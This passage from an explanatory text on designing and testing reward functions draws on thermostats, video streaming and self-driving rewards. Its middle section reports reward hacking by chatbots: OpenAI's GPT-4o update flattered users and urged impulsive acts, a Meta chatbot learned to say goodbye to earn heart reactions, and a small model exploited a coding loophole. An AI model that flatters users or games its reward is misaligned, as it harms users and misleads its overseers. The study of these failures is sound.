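where the average is over the situations and actions that the new policy produces. Suppose cars stand still on the ramp 1% of the time under the base policy and 50% under the new one. If we count only "standing" and "moving" as situations, χ² is about 24. If the base figure were 0.01%, χ² would be about 2,500. The penalty is λ√χ², with λ proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two rewards. A more reliable proxy therefore needs a smaller penalty.

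The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Numbers closer to zero are better, and those for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Simulator | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

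Optimising the proxy alone made traffic about 25 times worse than it was under the base policy. With the penalty, the agents did better than the base policy in all three simulators, achieving roughly 85% of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose but only 11% in the epidemic. An agent that has to stay close to familiar behaviour can't find a much better policy that is very different from it.

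These results also use the best penalty strength, which the researchers identified by looking at the true reward. A designer who can't see the true reward would have to guess it, although they found that this type of penalty works over a fairly wide range of strengths.

It matters that the penalty applies to the situations the policy reaches. Developers of language models commonly penalise differences in actions, but in the glucose simulator that approach failed to improve on the base policy. Giving slightly less insulin at each step changes each action only a little, but over time it takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Similarly, if a controller turns the furnace off slightly more often than the occupant would, the house could be much colder by the end of the week.

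Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent for the worst case instead. They consider every reward that has the assumed correlation r with the proxy and choose the policy that does best under the least favourable one. If the policy raises the proxy by g standard deviations, then the true reward changes by at least

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

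standard deviations. With r = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 2, the guaranteed gain is 0.2. If the same gain on the proxy requires much less familiar behaviour, with χ² = 5, the bound is −0.4 and the true reward may have fallen.

Across five environments, their method had better worst-case returns than the earlier penalty, as expected of a method that optimises worst-case return. Its average reward was also higher over a wide range of correlations, which is more informative.

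### Two chatbots trained on users' approval

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

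Before the release, a small user trial had gone well, but some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. Its user trials draw on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a model that earns a high reward by flattering users can pass the trial in the same way. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, reproduces the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Because OpenAI combined several changes in one update, we can't tell from this case how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings alone.

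*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta, more clearly isolates the effect of one signal, the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these "love" reactions, then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had. They randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

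| Weight on predicted love | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart when a conversation ends pleasantly. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. Both versions trained to earn hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

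The 28% increase amounts to only 280 extra hearts per million replies. The same version produced about 21,000 extra replies per million containing "bye". The 9.7% increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user may have sent many.

Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking at the lower weight, but "bye" became nearly three times as common in that version. In one of their samples, the model answers a greeting by saying it was nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day.

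The reward model had looked excellent before this training because its average score across ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of love reactions from real users. But none of those versions had been trained to get love reactions, so the correlation was weak evidence of how a version trained to get them would behave.

This kind of failure is easier to measure in programming tasks, because researchers can check whether a solution works. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studies a small language model that can exploit a loophole to collect reward without solving the problem. Every remedy tested brought the rate of exploitation below 20%, but only two preserved the model's real performance well. These were subtracting a penalty whenever the model exploited the loophole and filtering the examples used in an earlier stage of training. On two other sets of programming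 problems, larger penalties cut exploitation from 38% to 15% and from 14% to 3%. Such penalties require a reliable way to detect cheating, which is harder to build for a chatbot that may be telling users what they want to hear.

### Lost benefit, harm and lost users

Comparing a system with a base policy separates two kinds of loss. In the first, the system does better than what it replaced but worse than it could have done, so users miss out on a benefit. The occupant with 8 units of heating and 2 of hot water has lost out this way, and probably won't complain, because nobody has shown them the better split. The lower helpfulness scores at Meta may reflect a similar loss, although those scores come from another reward model and could also be wrong.

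A system harms users when it leaves them worse off than before, as with the blocked ramp or advice that encourages someone to act on a passing rage. An average can hide this harm, since many mildly pleased users can outweigh one who is badly hurt. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a very rare harm could have reached many of them.

Users may also stop trusting a system and leave. Han and colleagues chose love reactions partly because they correlated with retention. When love reactions made up 10 percentage points more of a new user's first-day feedback measure, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8% higher, while a 10-point rise in thumbs-down was associated with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already like a product may both leave love reactions and return to it. Even if love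 reactions did cause people to stay, training raised their rate by only 0.028 percentage points, which at the reported odds would move retention from 50% to about 50.005%. The trial measured love reactions, so it doesn't show whether the chattier goodbyes drove anyone away.

A bad reward can look better when unhappy users leave. Suppose 70 households rate a heating controller 8 out of 10 and 30 rate it 3, for an average of 6.5. If the unhappy 30 remove the controller, the average rises to 8, even though the heating hasn't improved.

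### When a rough reward does little damage

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the tendency to exploit a flawed proxy "an inevitable consequence" of compressed objectives, unconstrained optimisation and static evaluation. Evidence from simulators is more mixed. Four of the nine proxies Pan and colleagues tested caused no drop in true reward as the networks grew, and there was no reward hacking when the proxy and true rewards were very highly correlated.

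The type of error seems to matter. Four of the nine proxies included the right goods with the wrong weights, and only one of these did damage. The other five measured something different or measured in too few places, and four of them did damage. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the battery example shows why we might expect this pattern. If the designer includes hot water but gives heating twice its proper weight, the controller maximises 2√a + √b. It chooses 8 units of heating and 2 of hot water, which gives a utility of 4.24, only 5% below the best. With three times the proper weight, utility is 11% below the best. If the designer leaves hot water out, it is 29% below.

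A proxy that measures the wrong thing can also be harmless if optimizing it raises the true reward. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, although the game gives points for destroying enemies. More capable agents survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also earn points, so the true reward went up.

A reward that is harmless now may become harmful under stronger optimisation. The Riverraid proxy with too little weight on smooth flying did no damage as networks grew, but it lowered the true reward when the researchers trained an agent for longer. Guaranteeing a fixed minimum of the omitted good protects the user more reliably. If the house always reserves 2 units for hot water, the controller rewarded only for heating has to stop at 8 units, and the occupant keeps 95% of the best possible utility.

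## Writing a reward by hand: terms, units and exchange rates

The most direct way to give a learning system a reward is to write a formula. For a heated house, the designer has to take five steps:

1. List the outcomes that matter to the people affected. These include warmth while somebody is home, the gas bill, damp, and wear on a furnace that keeps switching on and off.
2. Choose a measure for each outcome. Warmth might become degrees away from a set temperature, just as an app that encourages toothbrushing might count seconds of brushing.
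3. Choose a common unit, so that degrees and cubic feet of gas fit into one sum.
4. Set each outcome's exchange rate with that unit.
5. Decide which outcomes should be limits that the system has to respect, instead of terms it may trade away.

### Discomfort in dollars

*The Neurothermostat* (Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier, 1996) describes a controller that decides every ten minutes whether a home's furnace should be on or off. Its formula has two terms, energy and the occupant's "misery", both in dollars. It has no term for wear on the furnace, because ten minutes between decisions is long enough to avoid damage from rapid switching.

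Energy was easy to price. The furnace cost $0.7135 an hour to run, or 11.9 cents for ten minutes. To price discomfort, Mozer and colleagues considered how many hours of work a person would lose by trying to work for a whole day in a home 5 °C colder than desired. Those hours times the person's hourly wage give α, the dollar value of one unit of misery. At a wage of $28, α is $28 if the cold costs one hour of work and $84 if it costs three. While somebody is home, the misery in an interval of δ minutes is

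misery = α × (δ/1440) × max(0, |setpoint − temperature| − 1)² / 25

When the house is empty, misery is zero. The fraction δ/1440 is the interval's share of a day. Subtracting 1 creates a *deadband*, a range of 1 °C on either side of the setpoint where misery is also zero. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones.

Suppose the room is 3 °C too cold for ten minutes. That is 2 °C outside the deadband, so the last factor is 4/25, or 0.16. The discomfort comes to 3.1 cents if a cold day means one hour of lost work, and 9.3 cents if it means three.

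Both figures are below the 11.9 cents that ten minutes of gas costs, but running the furnace can still be worth it because the heat lasts. By the paper's figures for the house, ten minutes of heating leaves it about 1.4 °C warmer than it would be without it, and most of that difference remains two hours later. If the occupant would otherwise spend those two hours 3 °C too cold, the heat prevents about 30 cents of misery even at the lower price. If the chance that anyone will be home is only one in three, the expected benefit is about 10 cents and the furnace should stay off. The Neurothermostat therefore predicts occupancy and plans two hours ahead.

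Mozer and colleagues state that a difference of 5 °C produces one unit of misery, but with the 1 °C deadband their formula gives 4²/25, or 0.64. A whole day at 5 °C too cold then costs $17.92 instead of the intended $28. Dividing by 16 instead of 25 would fix this and raise every misery charge by 56%. Anyone can catch such a mistake by trying the formula on a known case.

### An exchange rate that reverses a ranking

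Mozer and colleagues compared the Neurothermostat with three conventional policies in a simulated house, using eight months of records of when the sole resident of a real house was at home. The constant policy held 22.5 °C all day. The occupancy-triggered policy let the temperature fall to 18 °C whenever the house was empty. The setback thermostat did the same on a timetable based on the resident's average departure and return times. The table gives the average daily cost, including gas and misery.

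| Policy | A cold day costs 1 hour of work | A cold day costs 3 hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| Setback thermostat | $8.12 | $9.74 |
| Occupancy-triggered | $7.49 | $8.66 |
| Constant temperature | $7.85 | $7.85 |
| Neurothermostat | $6.77 | $7.05 |

Constant heating has the same score in both columns because the occupant is never cold. Occupancy-triggered heating scores better than constant heating in the first column and worse in the second, although the house, the weather and the resident's movements are identical.

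The table also shows roughly where the ranking changes. If the occupancy-triggered policy runs the furnace the same way in both columns, only the misery charge differs. The two extra hours of lost work add $1.17, or about 59 cents per hour, which leaves about $6.91 for gas. Occupancy-triggered heating is then cheaper as long as a cold day is charged as less than about 1.6 hours of lost work.

The Neurothermostat had the lowest cost in both columns. This is evidence about its planning, but it doesn't test the misery formula, because the simulated occupant's preferences followed that formula exactly. The outdoor temperature was also always 0 °C. Mozer and colleagues point out that the cost they reduced combines discomfort and energy, and that anyone who wanted only to save energy could "simply shut off the furnace."

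Money is a convenient common unit, but basing the price of discomfort on wages has odd consequences. The break-even point of 1.6 hours at $28 corresponds to an α of about $45. If two people each lose three hours of work on a cold day, constant heating is better under the formula for the one who earns $28 an hour, whose α is $84, but letting the house cool is better for the one who earns $14, whose α is $42. A retired person with no wage would have an α of zero and get no heat. Some effect of income is reasonable when people pay their own bills, since a dollar matters more to a poorer household, but it is much harder to defend when one controller weighs the comfort of several people.

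Panagopoulos, Alam and colleagues (2015), in *AdaHeat*, object to any fixed conversion of discomfort into money, because the right rate differs between users and changes with their health and finances. Their controller minimises

λ × expected discomfort + (1 − λ) × heating cost

where discomfort is the number of degrees from the setpoint times the hours spent there while somebody is home. The occupant moves λ up or down in fixed steps until the balance seems right. In simulations of a living room in Cambridge, England, a higher λ consistently meant less discomfort and a higher cost, so an occupant would know which way to move it. A rival controller with two settings lacked this property, and many combinations of its settings were worse than others on both comfort and cost.

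The exchange rate is λ/(1 − λ), so equal steps in λ change it by unequal amounts. Moving λ from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the rate by 4%, while moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles it. The simulations had no human occupant, so they don't show whether people would find a setting they like or keep adjusting it.

### Limits instead of weights

A designer can also make comfort a requirement instead of weighing it against energy use. Urieli and Stone (2013), in *A Learning Agent for Heat-Pump Thermostat Control*, required their simulated house to be between 69 and 75 °F (about 21 to 24 °C) from six in the evening until seven in the morning. The temperature didn't matter for the rest of the day, when the house was empty. Within those limits, the controller had to use as little energy as possible.

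A reinforcement learner still needs a number, so Urieli and Stone wrote the limit as a very large penalty:

reward = −energy − 100,000 × (miss at 6 pm)²

The miss is the number of degrees Fahrenheit by which the house is outside the range, and the penalty applies once a day, at six. If energy is in kilowatt-hours, a house that is 0.1 °F too cold at that time incurs a penalty equal to that for using 1,000 kWh, far more than a day's heating. Leaving the house that cold to lower the bill would therefore reduce the controller's total reward. Urieli and Stone expected customers to judge a thermostat by its worst behaviour rather than its average behaviour.

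The penalty discourages the controller from breaking the limit but can't guarantee that it won't. Over one simulated year in New York, the house was out of range at 6 pm on 23 days. Most of the protection came from a safety margin that the controller added to its temperature forecasts. Without the margin, the house was out of range on 138 days and used slightly more energy. With it, the 6 pm temperature stayed between 68.8 °F and 76.6 °F, so the house was never more than slightly too cold. Across 21 house sizes and three cities, the controller used 7.0% to 14.5% less energy a year than a standard thermostat, not counting three days of initial exploration.

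A limit also behaves differently from a weight when prices change. Among the three heating policies compared earlier, night setback was best when full comfort for an hour was worth 4 kWh. If the tariff triples and the occupant's budget doesn't, that comfort is worth 1.3 kWh, and the frugal policy becomes best. If the designer instead requires a comfort score of at least 0.8, night setback remains the cheapest permitted policy at any tariff. A healthy occupant might prefer switching to the frugal policy, but the limit is safer for a frail occupant who could fall ill in a cold room.

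Some reasonable compromises can't be selected by a weighted sum, whatever the weights. A policy is *Pareto efficient* if no other policy is better on one outcome without being worse on another. Panagopoulos and colleagues note that minimising a weighted sum always gives a Pareto-efficient policy but may not find all of them. Suppose that, in a draughty house, steady heat has a comfort score of 0.9 and uses 2.0 kWh an hour, night setback scores 0.6 and uses 1.3, and a frugal policy scores 0.5 and uses 0.8. Night setback beats the frugal policy only if the weight on comfort is above 5, and it beats steady heat only if the weight is below 2.3. No weight satisfies both conditions, but minimising energy use while requiring a comfort score of at least 0.6 selects night setback.

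Limits suit outcomes where the harm rises sharply beyond some point, and outcomes that nobody should trade for small savings. Inside the limits, though, the system treats all values as equally good. Urieli and Stone's reward adds nothing for keeping the room at 72 °F rather than 69 °F, even if the occupant would pay for the difference. The designer also has to decide what should happen in a hard frost, when the furnace can't reach the lower limit.

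### Two controllers in an Indiana house

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues found only 43 days of earlier tests of reinforcement learning controllers in real homes (*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control for Residential HVAC*, 2025). They added a month of testing in an occupied 1920s house in West Lafayette, Indiana, which had a heat pump and an inefficient electric backup heater. They compared the reinforcement learning controller with model predictive control, in which engineers fit a model of the house and the controller uses it to plan ahead, takes the first step of the plan and then plans again.

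Both controllers had an objective of the form

cost = $0.80 × peak power + $0.15 × energy + w × degree-hours from the target

Peak power is the highest demand in kilowatts over the next 24 hours, and $0.80 reflects typical commercial charges in the United States. The target temperature was 20 °C by day and 18 °C at night.

The controllers set w, the price of discomfort, differently. Every twelve hours, the model predictive controller tried a range of prices in its model of the house and chose the lowest one that kept the predicted percentage of dissatisfied people, calculated with the companion formula to PMV, below 10%. It then multiplied this price by 1.1 during the day and by 0.2 at night. The designers had chosen a limit on dissatisfaction, and the controller calculated the exchange rate needed to meet it. The learner couldn't easily test prices this way, so its price stayed at $3 per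 degree-hour.

That price is much higher than the Neurothermostat's. An hour spent 3 °C too cold costs $9 at the learner's price, but only 19 or 56 cents under the two assumptions Mozer and colleagues used. Inflation explains only a small part of the difference. Expressing discomfort in dollars exposes such differences but doesn't show which price is right.

| | Existing manual control | Model predictive control | Reinforcement learning |
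|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved at equal outdoor temperature | – | 20% | 22% |
| Energy saved at equal indoor–outdoor difference | – | 12.7% | 7.3% |
| Average predicted dissatisfied | 7.6% | 9.3% | 14.1% |

The learner's 95% interval for savings ran from 14% to 30%, so its lead in the first row is weak evidence that it saved more. The model predictive controller did better in the second row, which removes the savings that came from keeping the house colder. The two controllers also ran in different winters, with 23 usable days each, so some of the gap may come from the weather or the occupants' habits.

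The learner did not always follow the price in its own reward. On one cold day it set the thermostat to 19 °C instead of the target of 20, although the reward priced that discomfort at $3 an hour. By the heat-loss figures Mulayim and colleagues fitted before the test, holding the house one degree warmer would have taken less than 2 kWh an hour, even with the backup heater. That is under 30 cents an hour, plus perhaps $1.50 for a higher peak that day. The weight on discomfort therefore does not seem to explain the lower setting, although Mulayim and colleagues attribute it to that weight.

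More likely, the learner planned with a simpler internal objective, which squared the temperature error, and only gradually adjusted it towards the written one. A squared penalty is almost zero for the first tenth of a degree, so stopping slightly short of the target always scores better than reaching it. The written objective penalizes error at the full rate from the start.

The choice of sensor also affected the result. The learner's figure is 14.1% when calculated from the temperature of the air returning to the heating system, which reflects the whole house, but 10.1% when calculated from the thermostat's own sensor. Both figures depend on a formula that badly underestimates dissatisfaction in rooms it rates as comfortable, as the field data on PMV showed.

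The occupants could submit a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and they did so three times during the learner's month. One complaint came on the second day, while the controller was still adjusting. The other two came when the house was at exactly 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had said they preferred for that time. They were cold even though the controller had met the target in the formula.

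### Picture quality, stalls and smoothness

Video streaming has a reward formula that researchers have used widely and tested against viewers' opinions. A streaming player downloads a video in chunks of about four seconds and selects a bitrate for each. A higher bitrate usually means a sharper picture, but if the download falls behind, playback stalls. Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, trained a reinforcement learning controller called Pensieve to maximise

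total quality − μ × seconds of stalling − total change in quality between chunks

The last term rewards smoothness and has a weight of 1. Because viewers' preferences vary, Mao and colleagues used three versions of the formula, with different quality measures and values of μ. To make the exchange rates easier to judge, the last two columns below show how many seconds of stalling would cancel the benefit of a higher bitrate over ten chunks, or about 40 seconds of video.

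| Quality measure | μ | From 1.2 to 1.85 Mbps | From 1.85 to 2.85 Mbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitrate | 4.3 | 1.5 s | 2.3 s |
| Logarithm of bitrate | 2.66 | 1.6 s | 1.6 s |
| Points favouring high definition | 8 | 11.3 s | 3.8 s |

Accepting a three-second stall to move from 1.85 to 2.85 Mbps lowers the total reward under the first two versions and raises it under the third. In the first two, μ equals the quality score of a chunk at the highest bitrate, 4.3 Mbps, so one second of stalling cancels four seconds of video at that bitrate. The match suggests that the weight came from the scale of the quality measure, not from measuring how much viewers dislike stalls.

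Pensieve's average scores were 12.1% to 24.6% higher than those of the best existing method, but Mao and colleagues scored it with the same formulas they had trained it on. For *Assessing the Quality-of-Experience of Adaptive Bitrate Video Streaming*, Duanmu, Liu and colleagues (2020) had 97 people in a laboratory rate 1,350 half-minute videos from five streaming methods, each on a phone, a monitor or a large television. Pensieve got the lowest ratings of the five, worse than a simple rule that picks the highest bitrate below the recent average download speed.

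A new controller optimised a closer model of human perception, along with savings in bitrate. Its videos got ratings 30% higher than Pensieve's and 10% higher than the simple rule's. Duanmu and colleagues conclude that a better measure of viewers' experience would help more than better optimisation. But the formula wasn't Pensieve's only problem, because a conventional planner that optimised the same formula got higher ratings than Pensieve, though its ratings were statistically indistinguishable from the simple rule's. The best of eleven published models of viewing experience correlated only moderately with people's ratings.

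The ratings also show where the formula's terms have the wrong shape:

- The same bitrate looks different in different videos. Sport looks poor at low bitrates, while nature footage looks decent and gains little from extra data.
- The formula charges the same for every second of stalling. Viewers' ratings fell at first, levelled off after about two seconds, and began to fall faster again at about six.
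- Stalls lowered ratings about 10% more on a phone than on a monitor, so one value of μ doesn't suit both.
- The smoothness term penalises improvements in quality as much as drops, but viewers seemed to prefer changes for the better.

Other researchers have changed the formula to address some of this. *CBA* (2019) penalises only drops in quality. *FairStream* (2024) multiplies quality by a factor that shrinks with stalling, instead of subtracting a penalty, so a stall lowers the reward more when the picture is good. The original three terms are still common. *SABR* (2025) uses them to evaluate streaming controllers, and *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026) uses Pensieve, which has the same three goals, as a case study.

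Even with better terms, a designer would still have to choose weights for viewers with different preferences. On average, an individual's ratings in the laboratory correlated at only 0.67 with the group's mean ratings, so even a formula that predicted the mean perfectly would often be wrong about a particular viewer. About 90% of the participants preferred a picture that varied in quality to one that stayed poor. The other 10% preferred the steady, poor picture, so a smoothness weight chosen for the majority would give them the version they like less.

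## Testing a written reward

A designer can find many mistakes in a reward formula before training by working out a few returns by hand. Knox and colleagues developed eight "sanity checks" for this purpose while studying rewards for self-driving cars. The list below puts them in an order that the designer of a heating controller could follow.

1. Write out the whole problem, including the discount factor, the length of a time step and whatever ends an episode. Gaps suggest that the designer hasn't thought these through.
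2. Look for missing outcomes. If the formula has no term for noise, a furnace that roars at four in the morning costs nothing extra.
3. Look for outcomes that count twice. A charge for repairs and a charge for each furnace start both include the wear that starting causes.
4. Find every term that rewards a method instead of a result, such as a bonus for running the furnace before six. Remove it, or show that it is safe.
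5. Take two whole evenings that everyone ranks the same way, and check that their returns come out in that order.
6. Calculate how large a risk of a bad outcome the reward makes worthwhile, and compare it with the risk that people accept.
7. After training, look for loopholes. If the controller does something unwelcome, compare the return of that evening with the return of the same evening minus the unwelcome part. If the unwelcome version scores higher, the reward encourages it.
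8. Record the reason for every change to the formula. A change that only helps one learning algorithm perform better is a bad sign.

A failure at steps 4 to 7 shows a flaw in the reward, while a failure at any other step is a warning to look more closely.

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail. Only one of these fully described its problem, so the researchers wrote to the other papers' authors for the missing details. The researchers found no drastic loopholes, perhaps because the designers had already removed them by trial and error.

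### Comparing a crash with a parked car

For nine of the ten papers, Knox and colleagues could estimate the returns of two drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. They presume that everyone concerned would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards give the crash a higher score. (One of the seven comes from a racing video game, where crashing matters less.)

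The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress, and Knox and colleagues calculate that it subtracts only 0.00002 points for wrecking the car. A car that crashes 500 metres into a one-kilometre trip gets about 501 points, including small adjustments for speed and leaving the lane, while a parked car gets 0.

An agent trained on this reward still has a reason to avoid crashing, because a completed trip scores 1,003. The flaw matters when a safe trip is unlikely. On an icy night, the agent would set off even if it were certain to crash halfway.

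Comparing whole trips can also expose a flaw in a reward term that looks sensible on its own. Suppose the reward for progress is the fraction of the route that the car covers. One taxi always stops halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both earn an average reward of 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the taxi that cancels.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* turns such comparisons into a measure of how closely a reward's ranking matches a person's. The measure can mislead if the person's stated preferences differ from their actual ones, so it works best with comparisons as clear as the one between the crash and the parked car.

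### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward can rank individual outcomes correctly and still encourage dangerous gambles. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox scores a successful trip at 10, staying parked at 0 and a crash at −50. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so an agent maximising this reward would drive, although most people would rather leave such a car parked.

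In general, let a completed trip earn S, a crash cost C and staying parked earn 0. If the probability of a crash is q, driving and parking are equally good when

(1 − q) × S − q × C = 0, which gives q = S / (S + C)

This q is the *indifference point*. With S = C = 100, it is one half, so the agent would accept crashing on half of its trips. With scores of 10 and −50, it is one sixth.

The same calculation works for a home heating controller. If turning the heating off on a freezing night saves $5 and the reward subtracts $500 for a burst pipe, the controller will turn the heating off whenever the chance of a burst is below 1 in 101.

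Two of the nine driving rewards ranked the parked car above the crash. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated the indifference point, which is the crash probability at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. One of the two rewards, for crossing an intersection, gives +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each time step. Over a whole episode, the returns are about 0.8 for success, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for waiting until time runs out. Because waiting also has a negative return here, the indifference point is (0.8 + 1) / (0.8 + 10.1), or about 0.17. Although the collision penalty is ten times the reward for getting across, trying to cross still has a higher expected return than waiting unless the car crashes on more than about one attempt in six.

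The other reward was the most cautious of the nine, but it still accepted one crash per 1.02 km. (The paper prints the return of that crash as −515.71, but the 1.02 km follows from about −2,342, which is what the reward formula gives.)

Knox and colleagues compare this with police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17. They estimate that drunk drivers of that age go roughly 2,040 km per crash, and the most cautious reward would approve a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often. They assume that drunkenness multiplies the risk by 37, so sober drivers of the same age would go about 75,000 km per crash. Since the law forbids drunk driving and lets sober 16-year-olds drive, the two figures give very rough bounds on the risk that American society accepts.

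To match a human crash rate, the designer can solve for C. If each crash happens halfway through a trip, then

C = S × (km per crash ÷ km per trip − 0.5)

The table gives the required C when a completed trip earns 100.

| Standard to match | Km per crash | C for 1 km trips | C for 10 km trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drunk driver aged 16–17 | 2,040 | 204,000 | 20,350 |
| Sober driver aged 16–17 | 75,000 | 7.5 million | 750,000 |

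C is the total loss on a trip that ends in a crash, so if the car earns points for progress before the crash, the collision penalty has to be larger by that amount. The designer also has to decide whether a longer trip earns more. If a 10 km trip earns 1,000 instead of 100, C returns to about 7.5 million for the sober driver.

Another way to set C is to use a dollar value. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per death when weighing small reductions in risk. At that value, if a trip is worth $20, an agent would accept one death in about 580,000 trips.

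Such large penalties could stop the car from learning to drive. A beginner crashes so often that staying parked really is its best policy, so it may never move again. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or beginning training with a small penalty and raising it to its true value. Both approaches change how the agent learns the task without changing the reward that defines it.

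Software can undo a carefully chosen penalty. Some learning programs clip every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable. If a designer sets the reward to −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving, clipping changes the collision penalty to −1, and the agent accepts a crash on every second trip.

### Reward shaping

A controller that earns a reward only when someone comes home to a warm house may take a long time to learn to start the furnace an hour earlier. Designers often speed up learning with reward shaping, which adds rewards for behaviour that usually leads to good results, but the added rewards can change which policy is best.

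Suppose a house has two states, cold and warm. The true reward in the table below is comfort minus fuel. A designer who wants the controller to learn faster adds a bonus of 5 each time the house goes from cold to warm. The last two rows give the return with γ = 0.9, starting from a warm house.

| | True reward | With bonus for warming up | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold house warms up | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
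| Warm house stays warm | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Warm house cools down | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Cold house stays cold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Return from keeping the house warm | **20** | 20 | **15** |
| Return from cooling and reheating in turn | 4.7 | **28.4** | −0.3 |

With the simple bonus, the best policy is to let the house go cold so that the controller can collect 5 points for warming it again. The last column avoids this with a method that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives each state a number Φ, its potential, and adds to every step

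γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here Φ is 5 for a warm house and 0 for a cold one. Warming the house adds 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the controller still gets an early reward. But letting the house cool subtracts 5, so the controller gains nothing by cooling the house and warming it again. In the discounted sum of these extra rewards over an endless run, every potential cancels except that of the starting state. Every policy that starts in a warm house therefore loses exactly 5, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

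If the task can end, the final state needs a potential of zero, or the leftover potential will favour some endings over others. Knox adds that designers often overlook the method's other assumptions, including that the learner stores a separate value for every state. He also lists gradually reducing the shaping reward to zero during training as an option.

In the driving survey, Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers contained shaping, and two more arguably did. They had to use judgement because, when a paper doesn't state its true objective, it is unclear which reward terms are extra. Designers had rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight and not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

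The researchers studied ten rewards in detail, including eight of the 13 shaped ones. None of the papers that used those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or argued that the shaping was safe, and only two acknowledged using it. One of the two described a racing agent that failed to find the fastest line partly because its reward kept it near the centre of the track.

A penalty on fuel use can also conflict with safety, but people do want to save fuel. If the penalty has the right weight, giving up a little of another good to save fuel can make the whole trip better. Nobody wants a centred car for its own sake, so the car can score higher on the centring term while the trip gets worse in every way people care about.

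Designers can often avoid shaping by choosing a reward whose return has a plain meaning. In the earlier house-warming example, the reward is −1 per step, so the return is minus the time taken. Knox contrasts this with a reward of 1 for each step towards a goal and 0 for any other step. The return is then the number of steps taken towards the goal, and the agent maximizes it by stepping back and forth forever.

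### What happens when people write rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them doctoral students, write a reward for a small task. The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it should spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

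A correct reward was 1 for every step when the agent was fed and 0 for every step when it was hungry, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants added some kind of shaping. Of the 30 final rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when the food and water were close together, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of these trained people had failed to specify the task.

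One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best (1), being both was worst (−1), and being hungry but not thirsty was fairly good (0.3). The policy that maximizes this reward is to stand by the water and drink forever. The agent receives 0.3 at every step there, while going to the food risks a long walk back while thirsty, at −1 per step.

Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants chose rewards by ranking how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. These participants had training, but they showed the same confusion between immediate reward and long-term value that Regan and Boutilier had described in users.

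Participants tried about four rewards each, and the researchers tested whether each participant had *overfitted* the final reward to a particular algorithm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had overfitted. With a standard algorithm, one person's earlier reward kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per episode, while their final reward kept it fed for 0.2.

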